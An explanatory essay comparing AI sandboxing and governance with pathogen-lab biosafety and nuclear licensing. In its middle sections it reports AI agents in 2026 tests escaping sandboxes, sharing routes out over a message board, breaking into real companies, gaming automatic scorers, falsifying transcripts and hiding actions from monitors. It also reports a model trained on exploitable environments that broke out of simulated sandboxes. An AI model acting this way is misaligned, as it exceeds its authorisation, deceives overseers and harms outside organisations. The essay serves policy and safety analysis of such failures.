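In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day. They estimated that less than a gram of spores could have escaped. According to a second-hand account from Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who later emigrated, a worker removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but nobody recorded it in the logbook and the next shift started the machinery. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so the outbreak did not spread beyond the people who had breathed the spores.

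Foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads among livestock, broke out in August 2007 near Pirbright in southern England, where a public research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains, and that construction vehicles had carried contaminated soil towards the farms. The site's occupants had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. The ministry that licensed the site was also one of its main customers.

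The American lapses of 2014 were more mundane. In June, staff at a CDC laboratory sent anthrax to less protected laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. Nobody had verified that the method used to kill them worked. About 75 staff may have had contact with live spores, though none fell ill. A few weeks later, a government scientist found smallpox vials from the 1950s in a Maryland storeroom, outside the only two laboratories allowed to hold the virus under international agreement.

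Ten years earlier, researchers in Beijing had caught SARS, probably from virus that colleagues wrongly thought they had inactivated. Nine people fell ill and one died. In both Beijing and Atlanta, the walls and filters worked, but staff carried the hazard out because they believed it was harmless.

Nobody has a reliable worldwide rate of laboratory escapes, because neither the incidents nor the hours of work are fully counted. The American select agent figures are the most usable.

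| Year | Reports of releases | Workers who fell ill | Spread beyond the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 | 0 |

A "release" here includes a spill or an exposure inside the laboratory, so in most of these 658 reports one barrier failed while others held. That is about 2.5 reports a year for every 100 people with access. The number of reports rose by 61 per cent in two years while the number of approved people rose by less than 5 per cent, which could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Three years without an outbreak is also too short a record to show that outbreaks are acceptably rare. It rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one outbreak a year, and one a year would be intolerable for a contagious pathogen.

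### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had prepared and sent the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

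The scientific evidence linked the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. The letters and the flask contained the same unusual genetic variants, which the FBI found in very few other samples. In 2011 a National Research Council committee agreed that the evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but judged the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same variants could have arisen independently in another culture. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, which included Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory shortly before each mailing.

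If the FBI was right about Ivins, the laboratory's doors and filters made no difference because he was an insider with decades of service who was allowed to carry materials in and out. A separate panel of psychiatrists concluded that his medical history should have disqualified him from the job, had officials looked at it.

An inventory would probably not have caught him either. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but a thief can take a trace of bacteria without visibly depleting the flask and grow more at home. A thief can likewise copy model weights without altering the original, so a developer can't tell whether someone else has them by checking that its own copy is still there.

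### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic adapted biosafety levels for AI in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-1, the lowest of its AI Safety Levels, covered systems with no serious potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of that time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were little more helpful than a search engine. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined.

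As in a laboratory, a higher level required stronger safeguards. These were security measures, which protected model weights from theft much as containment keeps a pathogen inside a laboratory, and deployment measures, which limited what a model would tell its users or do for them. Deployment measures have no close equivalent in microbiology, because a laboratory has no users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the framework as a commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

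The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that software meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, 11 months after it was introduced. Anthropic disclosed this in August. Select agent laboratories must expect inspectors to look for such gaps, but Anthropic's policy relied on the company to find and disclose its own.

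Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Under the policy, the company still assesses catastrophic risks and publishes the results, now in regular Risk Reports, some of which outside experts review. The policy adds a roadmap of safety goals, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and includes notes on AI Safety Levels in an appendix. The company dropped its pledge to stop whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause alone if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April, Anthropic allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

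*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would break. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, so the effect of the change depends largely on whether they follow. The change also shows that the original analogy left out the regulator. A laboratory that pays for airlocks doesn't lose its market to one without them if a regulator holds both to the same rules. Anthropic copied the biosafety levels without the regulator, and found its most expensive promise hard to keep alone.

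*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define AI hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal cites biosafety levels as a model, but its binding levels and resident examiners would go well beyond the biosafety manual and are closer to the select agent rules.

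### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it had turned off many of the safeguards in the versions its customers use. The models ran as agents in separate sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet, but all could reach one internal service that supplied software. They used it to leave each other messages, and eventually to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

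*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it pass them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

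OpenAI had several chances to intervene, as its blog post and technical report show:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody made the significance of this clear to the leaders who dealt with the trouble in July.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to the cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
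- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

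The people who dealt with the crash on 5 July repaired a damaged server and restarted the tests within two days, without asking why agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. The shared service resembled Pirbright's drains because both connected compartments that everyone treated as separate.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says that giving the models the instructions and software from ChatGPT can cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims rest on experiments the company ran after the break-in, and it had improved its monitors with that incident in mind. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the missing safeguards mattered than that those safeguards will catch the next incident, which may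 look different.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. According to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors rely on.

The agents behaved differently, even though most of those involved ran on the same model. Some read the board, called the plan unethical and refused to join. One stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted permission it had no right to give. The failures therefore spread through contact, more like an infection than a design fault, rather than occurring independently or all at once.

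### One tester, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led other companies to check their records. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed. The models got in without breaking out of the test environment, because an outside contractor had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The instructions said that there was no connection.

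This resembles the CDC's anthrax shipment, in which staff treated live bacteria as dead, relying on a check that nobody had made. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest breach went undetected for about three months, and that the review began two days after OpenAI's announcement.

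OpenAI and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. The contractor, an Israeli firm called Irregular, said its customers' disclosures all traced to one flaw in one test scenario. This was a common-cause failure, since the companies compete and keep their models apart but had hired the same tester. *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, a post on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, adds Google, which confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May. Google said the model stopped by itself each time and gave this as a reason for not publishing the cases earlier.

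The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access for a cyber test, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside their task. A better-sealed sandbox would not have helped, because internet access was part of the test's design.

### Pauses and new barriers

The incidents led to several pauses. Some affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task.

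| Organisation | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (summer) | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| AISI | Its highest-risk cyber tests | From August until about the end of September |
| OpenAI (September) | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

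Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold for part of the summer. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, described Anthropic as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. The CDC's director responded to the 2014 lapses by halting all transfers of material from the agency's high-containment laboratories, and let transfers resume one laboratory at a time after a review. Each organisation decided for itself when the danger had passed.

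The new safeguards are more substantial than the length of the pauses suggests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during any training or testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the presumption of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

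Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They must also check that the task can be solved. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI reports tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and changes to the design of its tests.

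The summer's measures did not prevent another failure. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped work on its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to find or easy to notice.

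The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had also found weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

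On 16 October, three US agencies published ten practices for training and testing AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls, and to start or resume work only after a risk assessment has satisfied the leadership. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. The practices are voluntary, as the biosafety manual mostly is, and there is no equivalent of the select agent inspectors to enforce them.

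### A hazard that searches for the exit

A virus can escape through a torn glove, but it does not search for one, so laboratories can treat barrier failures as chance events. If three independent barriers each fail in one of every thousand spills, about one spill in a billion will get past all three.

The calculation changes for agents that try repeatedly. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a gap in the barrier in front of it. If 1,200 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

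1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

Three barriers are still very strong if an agent has to pass them all in a single attempt, because it would need about a billion tries on average to succeed. But if agents can reuse each gap they find and share it with the others, they need only about 1,000 tries per barrier, or 3,000 in total. The message board had this effect because what one agent learned stayed available after its run ended. Extra barriers help much more if an alarm at the first one leads somebody to close the gap before the agents start searching for a gap in the second.

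Closing the gap may not be enough. The repairs of early July removed the agents' first message board at OpenAI, but on 8 July agents built another by a different method. OpenAI notes that the model had been in training while the first board existed, and that training had rewarded similar improvised communication. The staff had in effect cleaned the room without changing what the model had learned.

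Developers have some influence, through training, over how hard a model tries to get past its barriers. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Another language model simulated the other systems in these scenarios, so the result shows that bad training can cause such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the real incidents. During a month-long review in the spring, Anthropic found faults in more than 10 per cent of its training environments, and it later learned that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

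Sandboxes have a great advantage over laboratories because developers can safely test them against the hazard they are meant to contain. A laboratory would not release Ebola to check its doors, but a developer can have a model attack a copy of its sandbox thousands of times, with nothing valuable nearby, and repair each hole it finds. A weaker model may miss holes that a stronger one would find, so the developer needs to repeat the test with each more capable model. The developer must also be able to detect an escape. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that methods of detecting a loss of control have not kept pace with models' capabilities.

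### Choosing a level before the danger is known

Microbiologists usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they open the tube. When they don't, as with a sample from an unexplained outbreak, they can start with strict precautions and relax them later. The closest biological parallel to AI is research that alters a pathogen, because the product may be more dangerous than any pathogen already listed. Researchers might, for instance, alter a flu virus to see whether it could spread more easily. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in October 2014, partly because of that year's laboratory lapses. In 2017 it replaced the halt with a review of proposals before the work began.

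Developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it during and after training. By then the weights already exist, behind barriers the developer thought would be sufficient for the model it expected. To choose the right level of containment, the developer has to test for dangerous abilities, which often means removing safeguards and asking the model to attack something. Most of the 2026 breaches happened in tests of this kind. Other checks didn't give much warning either. Anthropic said its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as that seen later in the incidents.

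The sensible lesson from microbiology is to treat an untested model like an unidentified sample and keep it under the strictest containment available until there is evidence that it needs less. This would be a considerable burden on developers, who train many experimental versions, most of them probably harmless. They would also need to know where every version is. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A running model can do more in those six days than a frozen virus can, although the smallpox vials in Maryland went undiscovered for about sixty years.

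### Built to be released

The methods used to contain pathogens can be applied to AI only to a limited extent, because pathogen laboratories are meant to keep anything dangerous from ever leaving, while AI companies train most of their models for millions of people to use.

A model's weights can stay on the company's guarded servers while the model reads customers' email and changes their files over the internet. Good containment protects the weights from theft but does not limit what the model does with the access a customer has given it. A pathogen is under its tightest control inside the laboratory, but in 2026 OpenAI's customers had versions of its models with more safeguards than the versions its own researchers were testing.

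Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those its agents used in July. Once such a model is public, the people who download it will decide whether to run it in a sandbox.

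## Nuclear power: licences, risk limits and safety cases

AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether their barriers are strong enough, but countries with nuclear power require a licence to build or run a reactor. To get one, the applicant has to convince a government agency that the plant will be safe.

The main danger comes from heat. Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat for days. If the pumps stop carrying that heat away, the fuel melts, which engineers call core damage. The public is at risk mainly if the containment building around the reactor then fails.

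### How a reactor gets its licence

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licence. Until 1975 a single agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it because the two jobs conflicted. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) blames weak separation of these jobs for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control.

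The applicant carries the burden of proof. It submits a safety analysis that describes the site, the design, the accidents that could happen and the equipment that would deal with each one. NRC engineers check the analysis against a published review plan, send back questions and repeat some of the calculations. An independent committee of experts gives an opinion, and local people can challenge the application at a hearing. A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it. The licence also sets operating limits. If a backup generator is out of order for longer than the licence allows, often three days, the operators have to shut the reactor down.

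The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The owner must give them an office and let them go where they like, and its staff must not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC moves inspectors to another site after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. Plant owners pay for much of this through fees, but the inspectors work for the agency.

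The NRC can also close a plant. In March 1987 it ordered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. The agency was slower at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection, but after the owner objected, they let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

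### The British safety case

British regulators rely less on detailed rules. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets goals, and the operator has to show in a safety case how its plant meets them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For example, an operator might claim that the reactor will stay cool if it loses its outside electricity supply, argue that two separate backup systems can run the pumps, and provide evidence that includes test records for both.

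Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that this work starts when development starts and continues until the system is retired. The designers first define the system's boundary to establish which risks they must address. They also state its operating conditions, because nobody can show that a machine is safe in every situation.

British operators must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 court decision about a coal mine, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Suppose an upgrade would halve the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. Over 40 years it would save 0.2 lives on average, a benefit of 400,000 pounds if officials value a saved life at 2 million pounds. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than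 ten times the benefit, the operator must install the upgrade unless it costs over 4 million pounds.

Once an American plant is running, the NRC can demand most new upgrades only if it shows that the gain in safety justifies the cost, whereas in Britain the operator has to justify leaving an upgrade out.

A safety case can become a formality. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The contractors had collected support for this assumption.

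### Multiplying the chances of failure

Regulators in both countries also expect an estimate of how often a serious accident will occur. Probabilistic risk assessment produces this estimate by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to the accident. The NRC published the first full probabilistic risk assessment for power reactors in 1975.

Analysts use an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard. In an illustrative example, a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start and run the cooling pumps, and the chance that both fail is 0.002. If both fail, batteries give the crew a few hours to restore power, but in one case in five nobody does so in time and the core melts. The containment then fails in one case in ten.

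| What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × 0.998 | 0.0499 |
| Both fail, but the crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| The core melts and the containment holds | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.000018 |
| The core melts and the containment fails | 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |

The last two rows add up to 0.00002, or one core-damage accident in 50,000 years. Analysts draw a similar tree for every starting event they can think of, such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake, and add up the results.

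The 0.002 chance that both generators fail already includes an allowance for common-cause failure. If each generator fails one time in 50, and the two fail independently, both will fail one time in 2,500. But if 8 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel or a flood, the chance of losing both is about five times higher, or roughly 0.002.

Engineers can estimate such figures because they have records. Operators regularly test their backup generators, so the industry has records of many thousands of starts. Experiments and well-understood physics provide much of the other evidence, such as how quickly fuel heats up without water.

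### One meltdown every 25 years

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is a one in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. For a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, it is one in 100,000. Neither benchmark is a legal limit, and both are proxies for a goal the agency adopted in 1986, that a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risks of dying in an accident or from cancer.

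One in 10,000 sounds very safe for a single plant. Verma and Williams put the number of reactors in operation at more than 400, and for a fleet of 400 the benchmark gives

400 × 0.0001 = 0.04

core-damage accidents a year, or one every 25 years. The benchmark for large early releases gives one every 250 years.

Three accidents dominate nuclear power's safety record. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactivity escaped. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, operators disabled safety systems for a test on a reactor with a dangerous design flaw. The reactor exploded, and about 30 workers and firefighters died within months. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, a tsunami flooded the backup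 generators, and three cores melted.

The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rates we would expect two core-damage accidents and 0.2 large early releases. There have been three core-damage accidents, which is unremarkable, since chance alone would produce three or more about a third of the time. (Counting melted cores gives five, and several small early reactors also suffered partial meltdowns.) The record on releases looks worse. If Chernobyl and Fukushima both count, there have been ten times as many as expected, and the probability of at least two by chance is below 2 per cent. Fukushima may not count as an early release, because Japanese officials had already ordered people nearby to leave when the largest releases occurred. If only Chernobyl counts, the probability of at least one release by chance is about 18 per cent.

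Chernobyl is an unfair basis for judging American plants because it had no Western-style containment building. But the accidents also exposed a weakness in the method itself, which relies on analysts to list what can go wrong. At Fukushima the same disaster cut the outside power and destroyed the backups, so an event tree that multiplied the two probabilities as if they were unrelated would have given far too low a figure for losing both. Verma and Williams point out that the height of the sea wall and the position of the generators were decided before construction began.

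### A licence for training a model

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments might introduce such licensing in stages. A frontier developer would first notify the government of a large training run. Later it would have to submit a case that the run was acceptably safe, much as the builder of a nuclear plant does, and in time it might need a regulator's approval before starting. The regulator could also block a model's release until the model had passed independent tests.

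Belfield would apply these rules to any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^26 operations. The amount of computation is a stand-in for danger, which a government can't measure before the model exists. A company that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would make much less sense if developers found ways to train dangerous models with less computation.

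Other works in Hatz's review base their proposals for a single AI regulator on the NRC. Some call for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Some suggest dividing inspections between private auditors, who would check a company's management and security, and public officials, who would test its models' most dangerous abilities.

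OpenAI had changed its position by June 2026. The blogger thezvi discusses its blueprint for a federal law in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The blueprint would use a government centre to evaluate the strongest models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". The policy writer Dean Ball welcomed this. He worried that the testing process could become a licensing system that no legislature had voted for if the government made it secret.

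Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, which include a risk assessment before companies train advanced models, government authority to block unsafe ones, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. In effect, this would be a licence. Representative Greg Casar called the proposals insufficient, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

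OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Nuclear operators similarly raise a new reactor's power in steps and check the plant at each one. But engineers know from a reactor's power how much heat they have to remove. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and two models with the same score could behave very differently.

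### Safety cases for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

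The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Altman explained that earlier company policies had focused on the risks of releasing finished models. OpenAI now prepares safety cases before certain runs that it expects to significantly increase a model's abilities.

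Its guidelines cover three safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended measures, such as penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, tracking how often models recognise a test, keeping records that agents can't alter, and using a monitor that pauses a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use.

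The guidelines also ask for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls them a good list to aim for, but would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a veto too. He also doubts that listing known dangers is enough for a very capable system. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima are some evidence that such lists can fall short even for machines that engineers understand well.

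In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Other developers had similar arrangements in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists Anthropic's board and trust and several internal councils at Google DeepMind. These arrangements resemble an applicant for a nuclear licence reviewing its own application.

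In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks outside auditors would not solve this, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy commercial pressure to say yes, and companies would carry on "dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". He also objects that a case about one model's release ignores other dangers, such as the theft of a company's methods. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. He prefers immediate limits, such as a ban on using models for AI research until they are six months old.

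The usual reply is that even a rough safety case forces a company to state its assumptions, so that somebody can check them. Before the July attack, OpenAI assumed that its agents were isolated from one another. If it had needed to defend that claim in writing, the message board that one of its teams had noticed in May would have contradicted it. This is a good argument for writing safety cases, but it depends on a reader who looks for contradictions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case never had to defend it against a determined critic.

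### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider working inside an AI company could be that critic. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Anthropic pledged to host independent experts inside the company as embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Embedded evaluators have access similar to that of the NRC's resident inspectors. Amodei's later proposals would give them "employee-like access" by law. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research had already shown the value of such access when it found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

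These evaluators have much less power than resident inspectors, however. A resident inspector works for an agency that can close the plant, and the owner can't send her away. An evaluator admitted under a voluntary pledge depends on the company's continued goodwill and can only advise it to stop. The pilot reviewers had not verified OpenAI's repairs, which a resident inspector would still be on site to check.

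In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and says that competition for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. His objection is weaker against the evaluators than against the pledges, because a law could adopt the same arrangement but have the evaluators work for an employer with power over the company.

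### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models, but developers of the most capable ones must test them, protect them from theft, and assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for a report explaining why a model's remaining risks are acceptable. This report is close to a safety case, although the developer sets the standard for what is acceptable.

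These duties fit released models better than models in training, and the July attack took place during internal testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the EU's act and California's frontier AI law, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

American states have mostly chosen disclosure and audits. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has provided for a register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find broken promises but has no basis for objecting that the company promised too little, whereas an NRC reviewer can refuse a licence for that reason.

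At the federal level, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but is not legally binding. Since then, there have been more proposals than new duties. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the British institute would help develop standards but was "not seeking to mandate requirements". According to Common Dreams, Amodei described his November proposals as only "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, adds that Amodei intends them as a minimum and opposes broad federal limits on state laws.

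Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. The nuclear industry has done this successfully. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners founded an institute whose experts inspect one another's plants. Verma and Williams quote a saying that explains why: "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere". But the institute works alongside the NRC, which can act against an owner who ignores the institute's advice. In the United States, the AI body would have no such regulator to support it.

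### Numbers that AI does not have

A developer could draw an event tree for its own sandboxes. Suppose it runs 100,000 agent tasks a year, and an agent tries to escape in one task in 1,000. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and the monitor misses one escape in ten, the developer should expect 0.1 undetected escapes a year, or one every ten years.

Some of these figures can come from tests in which staff plant harmful actions or attack the sandbox themselves. They hold only for the model tested, whereas a reactor's backup generators are no less likely to start after it is refuelled. If the next model tries to escape ten times as often, finds a gap ten times as often and evades the monitor half the time, the company should expect 50 undetected escapes a year, 500 times the earlier estimate.

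The frequency of attempts is the hardest number to estimate. Engineers know why pipes crack, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting misalignment. Test results are a poor substitute because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Long argues that applying familiar safety methods to advanced AI quickly runs into such unsolved scientific problems. Safety engineers also normally assume that a system will be used as intended in known conditions, which excludes a large part of the danger from a general-purpose model that anyone can misuse.

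Nuclear engineers also once lacked good estimates of risk. Verma and Williams attribute the safety of current reactor designs to decades of trial and error, and trace many of the rules to lessons from accidents. AI developers can also learn from contained failures, such as an agent that reaches the internet and does little there, but they can't rely on trial and error where the possible harm is unlimited.

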